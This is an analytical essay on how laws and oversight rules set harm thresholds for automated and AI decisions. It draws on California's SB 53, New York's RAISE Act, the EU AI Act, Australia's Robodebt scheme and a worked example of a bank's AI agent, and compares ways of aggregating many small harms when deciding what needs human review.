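SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. In July 2025, SB 53's threshold was still more than 100 people, but the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to an analysis for lawmakers, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The figure had fallen to 50 by 2 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), and the version of 5 September mentioned only a single incident.

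The Assembly committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists ways lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. The list omits the lower headcount, which broadened the bill, but only by adding incidents with 51 to 100 victims. Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" may have had a larger effect, because it could exclude harm that builds up over many incidents, however large the total.

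The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the 100-person threshold helped determine whether a release was legal.

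Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad obligations without enough detail (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She signed the Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*, 2026).

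The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's definition and drops the ban on risky releases. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Where the harm must come from |
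|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | more than 100 | one incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted | more than 50 | one incident |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 or more | no such condition |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | more than 50 | one incident |

### Forty-nine, fifty-one and five million

A single threshold like SB 53's sets the stakes at zero for up to 50 people and at the same level for any larger number. The law has no further step for five million victims, though that is about 98,000 times as many as 51. By contrast, the US military's approval rules could send a strike to a higher rank for approval as the expected death toll rose.

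Parts of the law allow finer distinctions. Developers may set several tiers of capability thresholds in their frameworks, and penalties depend on how severe a violation is. The lawmakers also wrote in their opening findings that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but that statement of intent creates no duty.

Regulators can enforce a step threshold without anyone first agreeing on an exponent. SB 53 also includes criteria for good thresholds. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier models and developers each year, it must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power and revenue meet these criteria fairly well. The fifty-person line, which the yearly review doesn't cover, meets them only after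 a disaster, when investigators can count the victims. Before that, a developer has to predict how many people its model might hurt, and no safety test can distinguish a future attack with 49 victims from one with 51.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that an earlier version of the definition was vague and lacked objective thresholds. The headcount is objective, but the complaint is partly fair to the rest of the definition, because the law doesn't specify how likely a "material" risk has to be. Two AI developers could both estimate a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe and disagree about whether that risk is material. The British limit for industrial accidents also started from 50 deaths, but officials paired that number with a frequency of once in 5,000 years.

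The definition also does not track expected harm. A model with a 1 per cent chance of injuring 1,000 people in a single attack would cause ten expected injuries, while one with a 50 per cent chance of injuring 40 would cause 20. Only the first model could pose a catastrophic risk under the definition.

### Five hundred separate conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice in 500 unconnected conversations, and one person is seriously injured each time. The total is ten times the fifty-person figure, but none of the incidents is a catastrophe under SB 53 because each has only one victim. The injuries would also not qualify because bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of model behavior the definition covers.

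The single-incident condition can exclude widespread harm even when the model gives a kind of help that is on the list. Suppose 500 strangers each get expert-level help with a chemical weapon from the same model, and each seriously injures one person. These injuries would not count, because each incident has only one victim. A single attack that seriously injured 51 people would count, although it did about a tenth as much harm. Under New York's original text, the 500 injuries could have counted together if the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented them.

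The outcome may depend on what counts as an "incident", which SB 53 doesn't define. If one faulty update caused all 500 injuries, a prosecutor could argue that releasing the update was the incident. That reading would fit the argument that a trigger should count everyone a single cause could affect. The developer could reply that lawmakers deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", the words that would most naturally have covered repeated harm.

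A single large incident can overwhelm hospitals, and the agency that receives the reports exists to deal with emergencies. The cause of 51 injuries in one attack is also easier to establish than the causes of 500 injuries in different places. These are good practical reasons for an emergency office to ask about large incidents first, but they don't show that the scattered injuries matter less.

### One death or several countries

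The European Union's AI Act has a much lower reporting threshold. Under Article 3(49), an AI system's failure is a serious incident if it directly or indirectly kills one person or seriously harms their health. Some damage to infrastructure, property, the environment or fundamental rights also qualifies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. For medical devices and their safety components, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report, or up to 10 if somebody has died.

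Providers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or what the Act calls a widespread infringement, which is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. The definition depends on the number of countries affected, not the number of people. It requires harm in at least two member states besides the one where the breach began or the company is based, or the same kind of harm in at least three at once. A provider could therefore have ten days to report an error that killed 1,000 people in one country, but two days to report hiring software that unlawfully rejected women in three countries.

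The Commission's draft narrows this in two ways. A widespread infringement must also be a serious incident, and breaches of fundamental rights are reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". The Commission gives no figure for "large scale", so the number of people affected still matters, but someone has to judge it case by case. Without the restriction, it says, authorities would receive many reports that required no action.

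Like California's incident reports, these reports come after the harm, so they can't stop an action in advance. But because a single victim is enough to require a report, the authorities can add up the cases. If a high-risk system that wasn't a medical device seriously harmed the health of 500 people, one at a time, its provider would have to report each case, and officials could notice the pattern. The Commission lists this kind of early warning among the aims of the reporting duty. SB 53 wouldn't require anyone to report the same 500 cases unless they met one of the law's other conditions, such as a loss of control.

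### Counting users instead of victims

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, bases its threshold on the number of users, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have extra duties once the Commission designates them. They must assess the risks their services pose to society at least once a year, reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. The risks include threats to elections, fundamental rights and children's wellbeing, most of which build up across many small interactions.

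This threshold counts a service's users rather than the people it harms, so a company can apply it without predicting casualties. But the number of users is a poor guide to how dangerous a service is. If a service with 50 million users seriously injures one in a million of them, 50 people are hurt. If a service with one million users injures one in a hundred, 10,000 people are hurt, yet only the first service is above the threshold. A user threshold is better suited to deciding who must look for problems than to deciding how serious a problem is.

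### Does a legal line have to match moral weight?

Defenders of the fifty-person line can say that lawmakers need a line somewhere, and that a simple one gives companies less to argue about. The line was never meant to measure how bad a disaster is, just as a voting age of 18 doesn't imply that people's judgment suddenly improves on their 18th birthday. California's lawmakers also wanted to learn about the most serious risks without burdening smaller companies. SB 53 leaves all other legal duties in place, so 49 injured people can still sue, and other regulators can still act.

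That answers the complaint about 49 and 51 victims better than the complaint about scattered harm. Companies have limited safety staff and will probably give priority to the risks they must report on by law. The Assembly committee noted in its July analysis that bias, privacy violations, unreliable answers and lost jobs had already had real effects, while large-scale attacks and loss of control were still debated. SB 53 requires reports about large-scale attacks and loss of control. It is hard to know whether this takes attention away from the other harms without seeing how companies change their budgets and staffing.

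SB 53's whistleblower rules protect certain safety employees who report either a violation of the law or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who discovered that a model was seriously injuring users one at a time would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

A legislature could keep the fifty-person threshold and apply it to all the serious injuries that one model contributes to in a year. The 500 chemical injuries would then cross it at the 51st. But very popular models will have some users who are harmed by coincidence. If a model has 100 million users, and one in a million would have been seriously injured soon after a conversation anyway, that is 100 people, twice the threshold. Investigators would need reports of individual cases to work out how many injuries the model had contributed to.

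## Robodebt: hundreds of thousands of decisions and no trigger

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The harm came one letter at a time, so a rule like California's, which counts only the victims of a single incident, could easily have missed it.

According to *Accountability and justice*, the report of a Senate inquiry, the scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the prime minister of a later Australian government, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

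The technology was simple. Robodebt compared two sets of records and did some division, with no machine learning.

### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only totals for longer periods. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, describes how the Department of Human Services used those totals. The department's software compared them with the earnings people had declared. Where the two differed, the department asked the person to confirm or correct their income online. If the person didn't reply or left gaps, the software spread the total evenly over the period of employment and used the average for each missing fortnight.

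Suppose a casual worker stays on a shop's books all year but gets shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. She earns A$1,400 in each of those, or A$18,200 in total, and claims no benefit. In each of the other 13 fortnights, she earns nothing and receives A$500 in benefits. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She has received the right amount and owes nothing.

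Averaging turns her earnings into A$700 for every fortnight of the year. At that income her benefit should have been A$300 a fortnight lower, so the software calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$300 = A$3,900. If she never answers the letter, the software also adds a 10 per cent recovery fee, bringing the debt to A$4,290.

The method can also err in a person's favour. Someone who hid A$2,600 of earnings from a single fortnight would owe A$500, but averaged over a year those earnings are only A$100 a fortnight, so the software would find no debt. Averaging works well only for people with steady earnings, which many welfare recipients don't have.

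### The checks that disappeared

Before Robodebt, the department's data matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000, because they didn't have the resources to look into the rest. Under the new system, the department planned to review every discrepancy since 2010–11. It expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, about 39 times the number it used to investigate each year.

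Much of the saving came from no longer asking employers for information. The department had legal powers to request it, but now left recipients to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held several years earlier. The first letters didn't include the phone number of the team handling the debts, and many people who complained hadn't realised that the software would average their income.

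The old checks were slow and expensive, but they limited how many mistakes the department could make. At 20,000 investigations a year, the department would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people.

Having people involved wasn't enough by itself. From July 2015, before the software was ready, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. An employee who must follow the same rule as the software, with the same evidence missing, will produce the same debts.

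### Who knew, and who failed to stop it

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme had lasted so long.

Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The scheme was also unlawful because it didn't follow the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the inquiry found that this conflict was known from the start. An official summary, APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, quotes Holmes's finding of "dishonesty and collusion"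 to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Holmes also named four institutions that should have checked the scheme but did nothing to hinder it: the Ombudsman, the information commissioner, the office that coordinates government legal services, and the tribunal that hears welfare appeals.

The Ombudsman's failure is especially relevant to oversight triggers because that office did review the system. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. He therefore concentrated on whether people could understand and use the system, and recommended clearer letters, more help and a gradual expansion. But the A$3,900 debt in the example above would have met the same standard of accuracy. The scheme continued for another two and a half years after his review.

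The share of failures that a review prevents, r, is close to zero if the reviewer asks the wrong question or officials conceal the answer. A trigger for a scheme like Robodebt would need to specify what the reviewer must establish, including whether the method is lawful and how often its results match people's payslips. The reviewer should also be independent of whoever wants the savings.

Compensation is still under way. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will receive payments exempt from tax and income tests. A law to protect payments made in a second class action, known as Knox, received royal assent on 18 September 2026, according to *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) on OPAX, a site that tracks Australian legislation.

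### One letter or one policy

If the department had applied a decision-level trigger to each debt, using the figures from the earlier bank example (a review costs 100 and r·p is 0.01), stakes above 10,000 would have justified a review. A typical debt of A$4,000 falls below that threshold, so the letter would have gone out without review. The same could have happened with each of the other 432,999 letters, just as strikes that each stay under a limit can together cause thousands of deaths.

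The result depends on p, the chance that a debt is wrong. If half of the debts were wrong and a call to the employer would catch 90 per cent of the errors, r·p would be 0.45. The expected benefit of checking one A$4,000 debt would then be A$1,800, and the trigger should have stopped every letter. To estimate p, an official would have had to check a few hundred randomly chosen debts against payslips, because a single file would show a plausible income and correct arithmetic even if the debt was wrong.

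In about 20 per cent of cases, the department raised no debt after hearing from the person. Glenn says it was a mistake to call this an error rate, since manual investigations had ended the same way about as often. The figure also does not count false debts among people who never replied.

A policy-level trigger would have required approval for the whole scheme, counting everyone it would affect, before the first letter went out. It should apply to changes as well as new rules, including changes outside the software's calculations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) notes that the method of calculating debts hadn't changed, but the information used in it had. A trigger that applied only to new formulas would have missed the decision to stop contacting employers.

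Suppose that a legal opinion and a test on a sample of debts would have cost A$100,000. If there was a 10 per cent chance that the whole method was flawed, and the review had an even chance of preventing the failure, it was worthwhile for stakes above A$2 million. Counting each person's harm as A$4,000 gives these results:

| Rule | Stakes of one debt | Stakes of the policy | Review the policy? |
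|---|---|---|---|
| No aggregation (flat) | A$4,000 | A$4,000 | no |
| Logarithmic | A$4,000 | about A$56,000 | no |
| Square root | A$4,000 | about A$2.6 million | yes, barely |
| Full aggregation (linear) | A$4,000 | A$1.73 billion | yes |
| Limited aggregation, gate at A$1,000 | A$4,000 | A$1.73 billion | yes |

As with the bank's filter, the choice of rule makes no difference when the trigger applies to one debt at a time. At the policy level, full and limited aggregation would both justify a review, even if it cost hundreds of times as much. The considerations against a review were budget savings and delay, neither of which was a life-or-death claim that could make the debts irrelevant to a limited aggregationist.

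A gradual rollout doesn't replace such a review. Robodebt had a two-stage pilot in 2015, then the 100,000 cases that staff handled manually, then a limited release of 1,000 cases in July 2016, and full automation that September. Stages like these help only if somebody measures the errors at each one and has the power to stop the rollout.

Some policy-level triggers can apply regardless of how many people are affected. The Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. It also recommended a system for bringing important tribunal cases to senior officials' attention. When a tribunal cancels one person's debt, somebody should check whether the same reasoning applies to everyone else's.

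### Were the individual harms small?

The table treats a false debt as a loss of A$4,000, which is eight fortnights of benefits for the casual worker in the example. The Senate inquiry described the emotional and psychological harm as devastating for many people. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, a policy paper by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026), says there were links to self-harm and suicide in some cases.

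This changes the result for people who don't think harms add up. Suppose a false debt gives each recipient a one-in-100,000 risk of death, a figure chosen only for illustration. With 433,000 recipients, the chance that at least one of them dies is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^433,000 ≈ 98.7 per cent

If a death counts as A$10 million, the expected largest harm to any one person is about A$9.9 million, well above the A$2 million needed for a policy review. Someone who considers only the worst individual harm would therefore also have required a review if they judged harm ex post, by what happens to the unluckiest person. If they judged it ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, they would still not have required one, because the risk of death adds only A$100 to each person's A$4,000.

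The ex ante view gives a different answer for people already in serious distress. If a false debt gave someone a 1 per cent risk of death, the harm to that person alone would be A$104,000, more than ten times the decision-level trigger's threshold for a check. The department planned to have staff help customers it had identified as vulnerable, and Glenn recommended widening that group, but this protects people only if the department knows their circumstances. The Royal Commission recommended recording anything that might make it hard for a person to respond, and identifying which vulnerable groups each new program would affect before it begins.

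One could also object to Robodebt without measuring the harm, although the number of victims made the failure much worse. Demanding money from someone without proof that they owe it wrongs that person even if nobody else gets a letter. A flat rule against raising any debt from averaged income alone would have stopped the scheme at the first case.

### When one system makes everyone's decision

For some decisions, scale may create a wrong that doesn't exist in a single case. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue this about hiring and lending in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. If a manager interviews only applicants wearing purple shoelaces, the policy is foolish, but it is less clear whether it wrongs the people it excludes.

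Creel and Hellman don't think a decision wrongs applicants just because it is arbitrary. They consider a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. An employer who picks badly harms the business, but applicants generally have no right to an employer who pursues its own interests well. If the employer had a duty to serve applicants or society, breaking that duty would be wrong, but the arbitrariness would no longer explain why. Applicants may still have other rights, such as a right not to face discrimination.

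They think the situation changes when the same software makes the decision everywhere. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them, making about 2,000 wrongful rejections in total. If the employers make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, so almost certainly every applicant is accepted by at least one employer. If all ten use the same software, the same 200 people are rejected by every employer, and the other 800 are never rejected.

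Both cases involve 2,000 rejections, but the second is worse because 200 people have lost every opportunity. Each of them has a serious complaint, which would be just as strong if there were only one such person. The argument therefore doesn't require adding up harms to different people. The relevant scale is the number of opportunities one system controls, not the number of people it rejects.

A full aggregationist could reply that losing all ten opportunities is much more than ten times as bad as losing one. This view would also favour independent decisions, but by raising h, the harm to each person, rather than the exponent on n. On either account, an oversight trigger should reflect how much of one person's life depends on the same system. If most banks used one AI agent to detect fraud, a customer it wrongly flagged might be unable to open an account anywhere, yet a trigger at each bank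 would count only one refusal.

Creel and Hellman would reduce the problem by making systems less uniform, for example by adding some randomness to their decisions. They point out that ordinary fairness tests may not detect the problem, because software can treat men and women equally and still reject the same individuals at every company.

Their argument applies only partly to Robodebt. It concerns fields without specific criteria for decisions, whereas social security law sets out how to calculate a person's income, so even an isolated false debt was a wrong. Randomly varying the calculation would not have fixed this. But the scheme did have the uniformity they worry about. One staff member's error might not recur when a colleague handled the next case, but averaging made the same kind of error for everyone with irregular earnings, and could repeat it for the same person for each year back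 to 2010–11. In a submission quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, part of a Senate committee's report, a law school similarly says that AI can turn violations affecting a few people into systemic ones.

### Australia's attempts at reform

The government accepted the inquiry's recommendations to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead the effort to regulate this area. In September 2026, Chaney told parliament that the government still hadn't put the recommendations into practice, according to *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026).

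Meanwhile, automation has spread. Kate Chaney MP (2026) cites findings that at least 23 agencies used automated decisions and only four said so on their websites. For most of a year, a tool set the level of home support for older Australians, and staff who thought a result was wrong couldn't change it. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* page (2026) says the government relented after a Senate revolt, but let staff override only results that were "clearly incorrect". *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that parliament passed a disability insurance bill in August amid a dispute over automation. Academics at the University of Technology Sydney had warned that the bill would weaken protections that apply when a person makes the decision (UTS, 2026).

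Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, a private member's bill, on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a decision, explain automated decisions to the people they affect, and let a person override the results of high-risk systems. The Bill would also create a public register and give the Ombudsman power to audit agencies. The risk assessment, a policy-level check, would have been more useful against Robodebt than the power to override single decisions, since no agency could properly check 783,000 cases a year with staff who used to handle 20,000.

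Chaney's policy paper, which the Bill follows, gives three examples of what could make a system high-risk: a significant effect on an individual's rights, a very complex decision, or little human oversight. The number of people affected isn't among them. Robodebt would probably have counted as high-risk anyway, because it imposed debts on individuals with little oversight. The paper also covers ordinary software, whereas the government's current AI policy wouldn't apply to a system as simple as Robodebt.

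Other Australian rules also focus on the individual. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) says that laws permitting automated decisions should include safeguards and should usually treat a named person, such as a minister, as having made each decision. From 10 December 2026, organisations' privacy policies must disclose certain automated decisions, including those made with ordinary software, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. The law firm HWL Ebsworth explains that this requirement depends on whether a decision could significantly affect the rights or interests of "an individual".

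These rules work poorly for small losses to very large groups. If a simple error underpaid two million people by A$5 a fortnight, they would lose A$260 million a year. But each underpayment would probably be too small to count as significant, and the calculation wouldn't be complex. Under the policy paper's examples, the system might still count as high-risk because it lacked human oversight, but an agency could try to avoid that label by having an official look at a few cases.

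## One AI agent and ten million accounts: what each rule would do

Australia's rules for automated decisions mostly depend on how much a decision matters to one person, which leaves a gap when a decision affects many people slightly. Guidance for AI agents in 2026 has a similar gap. It usually bases the need for human approval on how risky and sensitive an action is and whether anyone can undo it. A bank that followed this guidance would still have to work out how much a small inconvenience to ten million customers adds to the risk.

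### What should make an agent pause

In its government framework for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells organisations to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action. It names four kinds: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that users set themselves. The number of people affected isn't a separate category. An instruction to freeze 40,000 accounts might count as high-stakes, but the organisation has to decide how much the number of accounts raises the stakes. It might also count as unusual, but only until batches of that size became normal.

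OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should state its assumptions or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if the bank details have changed. That trigger depends on an irregularity in a single payment, so it works the same way however many people the agent serves.

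The revision also expands the guidance on side effects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found that the rule on controlling side effects had moved down a level. Users and developers couldn't override it before, but now a user can do so explicitly. He regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already authorise. When a bank's agent freezes accounts, the customers affected usually aren't the people instructing it, so a default those people can switch off gives customers little protection.

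The previous version shows how a headcount limit could fit in. OpenAI (2025) told the model to agree with the user beforehand on what the model could do alone, and to prefer actions that were easy to reverse and caused little disruption to users and non-users. It suggested recording the agreement in a form with fields for permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. The form had no field for a maximum number of people, but a developer could easily add one. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its always-on agents. Users define what an agent may do alone, and the agent goes through a separate check before it acts.

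The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow it yet. European law will be more binding, but the EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The Act classifies systems by their purpose, not by how many people they affect. The paper also argues that the Act's oversight rules are a poor fit for agents meant to run largely without human involvement.

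### How well people review an agent's requests

Asking a human helps only if that person can spot a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make people worse at this over time. When an agent keeps asking for permission, people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. The more reliable a system is, the less practice its supervisors get at taking over, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

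Expertise doesn't reliably protect against this. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Similarly, a bank employee might approve a plan to freeze accounts linked to a fraud ring without checking which accounts the instruction would select.

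Anthropic measured how people use its agents and found that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. This can work well for a programmer who can undo a bad change, but it helps less when customers have already lost access to their money.

These findings don't give a value for r, the share of failures that a review prevents, and a bank can't calculate it from its approval records. Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's requests are mistakes. A reviewer who approves everything without looking has an approval rate of 100 per cent, while one who catches half the mistakes and never rejects a sound request has a rate of 99 per cent. The bank could tell these reviewers apart by planting known errors among the requests. If a reviewer catches 50 out of 100 planted errors,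 the bank would estimate r at 50 per cent, plus or minus about ten percentage points.

The value of r can also depend on the trigger. Suppose an employee who gets 20 requests a day catches half of the mistakes, but one who gets 200 catches only 5 per cent. If the rate of mistakes is the same, both employees catch the same number, although the second reviews ten times as many requests. The second employee also has only a 5 per cent chance of catching the most dangerous request of the day, compared with 50 per cent for the first. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect some attackers to cause this kind of fatigue deliberately.

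### Three actions at one bank

A bank has ten million customers and lets an agent manage their accounts. The agent is about to do three things:

- freeze one person's only account for a month, by mistake
- make a technical change that delays every customer by one minute
- introduce a fraud rule that gives each customer an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a wrongful month-long freeze, so that about 100 people lose access to their money

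Suppose for now that harm is proportional to time lost. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so ten million lost minutes equal about 231 month-long freezes.

To decide whether the agent should ask first, we also need to assume some costs. We value the harm of a month's wrongful freeze at $4,320, which makes a lost minute worth ten cents. A review costs $100 for a single freeze, $1,000 for the technical change and $10,000 for the fraud rule. Each review has an even chance of preventing the harm. The single freeze looks like any other, and 2 per cent of such freezes are mistakes.

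The table gives the stakes in monthly freezes, assuming the single freeze is a mistake. The last column shows which actions would justify a review.

| Rule | Single freeze | One-minute delay | Fraud rule | Ask first about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 231 | 100 | delay, fraud rule |
| Sublinear (exponent 0.5) | 1 | 0.07 | 10 | fraud rule |
| Superlinear (exponent 1.5) | 1 | 732,000 | 1,000 | delay, fraud rule |
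| Limited aggregation | 1 | 0 | 100 | fraud rule |
| No aggregation, ex ante | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | none |
| No aggregation, ex post | 1 | 0.00002 | almost 1 | none |

None of the rules justifies reviewing the single freeze, because checking it would cost $100 and save an average of $43 (half of 2 per cent of $4,320). The choice of rule makes no difference for any action that affects one person. A bank that wants a human to check before anyone loses access to their only account needs a separate rule about severity.

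The linear rule ranks the delay first, then the fraud rule, then the single freeze. The superlinear rule gives the same order with much larger gaps, while the square-root rule ranks the fraud rule first and the delay last. Under a rule of the form h·n^α, the delay ranks above the single freeze when α exceeds about 0.66 and above the fraud rule when α exceeds about 0.93, so α only has to fall slightly below 1 for the fraud rule to rank first. An employee or a language model with a weak sense of large numbers would probably rank the delay last.

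The square-root figure for the fraud rule is based on the 100 people it harms. If the bank instead counted all ten million people at risk and used each person's expected loss, the stakes would be only 0.03 and the fraud rule would rank last.

Limited aggregation ranks the delay last because a minute's wait is trivial next to a month without money, so no number of lost minutes can outweigh the single freeze. The table applies this view to the people the fraud rule will actually harm. If we judged by each customer's prospects instead, each would lose an expected 26 seconds under the fraud rule, less than under the technical change, and neither action could outweigh the single freeze.

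Francis's view lets small risks of serious harm count without letting them exclude minor harms, and here it ranks the three actions in a cycle. The fraud rule outweighs the single freeze because about 100 people lose their accounts for a month instead of one. The single freeze outweighs the delay because losing an account for a month is serious enough to exclude lost minutes. But the delay outweighs the fraud rule, because an expected loss of 26 seconds per person can't exclude a lost minute, and the lost minutes have the larger total. The cycle matters if one employee can review only one of the three actions, but not if the bank compares each action only with the cost of reviewing it.

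Someone who rejects aggregation altogether has to choose between the ex ante and ex post views of the fraud rule. It is the least serious of the three ex ante, but practically as serious as the single freeze ex post, because somebody is almost certain to lose their account. Even on the ex post view, the benefit of reviewing it can't exceed $2,160, half the value of one freeze, so a $10,000 review isn't worthwhile, though a $2,000 review would be.

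The fraud rule may also prevent a lot of theft, and on balance the bank may be right to introduce it. The bank should still review it first, because an analyst might find a way to stop the same thieves while freezing fewer innocent customers' accounts.

### Is a month just 43,200 minutes?

The comparison with 231 freezes depends on treating a month without money as 43,200 separate minutes of waiting. A customer may not notice the first minute, but after a few days they may miss a rent payment, and after several weeks they could face eviction, as some of Bank of America's cardholders did.

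Suppose harm grows with the length of the interruption raised to some power β. The one-minute delay is then equivalent to

10,000,000 / 43,200^β

monthly freezes. At β = 1, the result is 231. At about 1.08 it falls to 100, level with the fraud rule, and at about 1.51 it falls to one. If harm grows with the square of the time, the whole delay is only about 0.005 of a freeze. A full aggregationist would then put the delay last, just as a limited aggregationist does. So someone who finds it absurd to give a minute's delay priority over 100 frozen accounts doesn't have to conclude that small harms never add up. They may only doubt that a month is 43,200 times as bad as a minute.

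The assumption could also understate the harm of the delay. A minute may be trivial for most people but serious for someone who is paying for an emergency taxi or buying a house just before a deadline. If the delay hurt one customer in 100,000 as much as a month's freeze would, it would seriously harm 100 people, which an average of one minute per customer would not show. Limited aggregation would then count those people, and the delay would be as serious as the fraud rule.

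A reviewer should therefore ask who would be seriously harmed by a delay, and when the change will happen. If only 100,000 customers are using their accounts at three in the morning, running the change then would avoid 99 per cent of the harm. The agent might think of this without help, but an employee would be more likely to know that the bank also pays hospital wages at that hour.

### Too few reviewers

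Asking about each person separately is impossible at this scale. If an employee spent two minutes on each of the ten million customers, the work would take about 333,000 hours, or more than 200 years for one person working 1,600 hours a year. It would also be pointless for the technical change, because each check would take twice as long as the delay it might prevent.

The fraud rule gives the bank a real choice about what to review. Suppose it freezes 5,000 accounts, including the 100 wrong ones, so 2 per cent of the freezes are mistakes. The bank could check every freeze beforehand, or review the rule once before it takes effect:

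| | Cost | Wrongful freezes prevented, on average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each freeze | $500,000 | 50 | $216,000 |
| Review the rule once | $10,000 | 50 | $216,000 |

Both approaches do the same amount of good on average, but reviewing the rule costs a fiftieth as much, which is the practical case for a policy-level trigger. However, individual checks would probably catch about half of the mistakes, while a single review might prevent all of them or none. If the reviewer misjudges the rule, all 100 customers are affected.

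The bank can reduce that risk by spending some of the money it saves on helping customers after a freeze. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an agent's actions can harm people who never gave it any authority. They conclude that these people need their own ways to find out about a decision, challenge it and get a remedy. If every wrongly frozen customer could reach somebody who restored their account within a day, the expected harm would fall from 100 month-long freezes to the equivalent of about three. An appeal does little for a customer whose payment was a minute late, so the bank has to deal with that harm beforehand.

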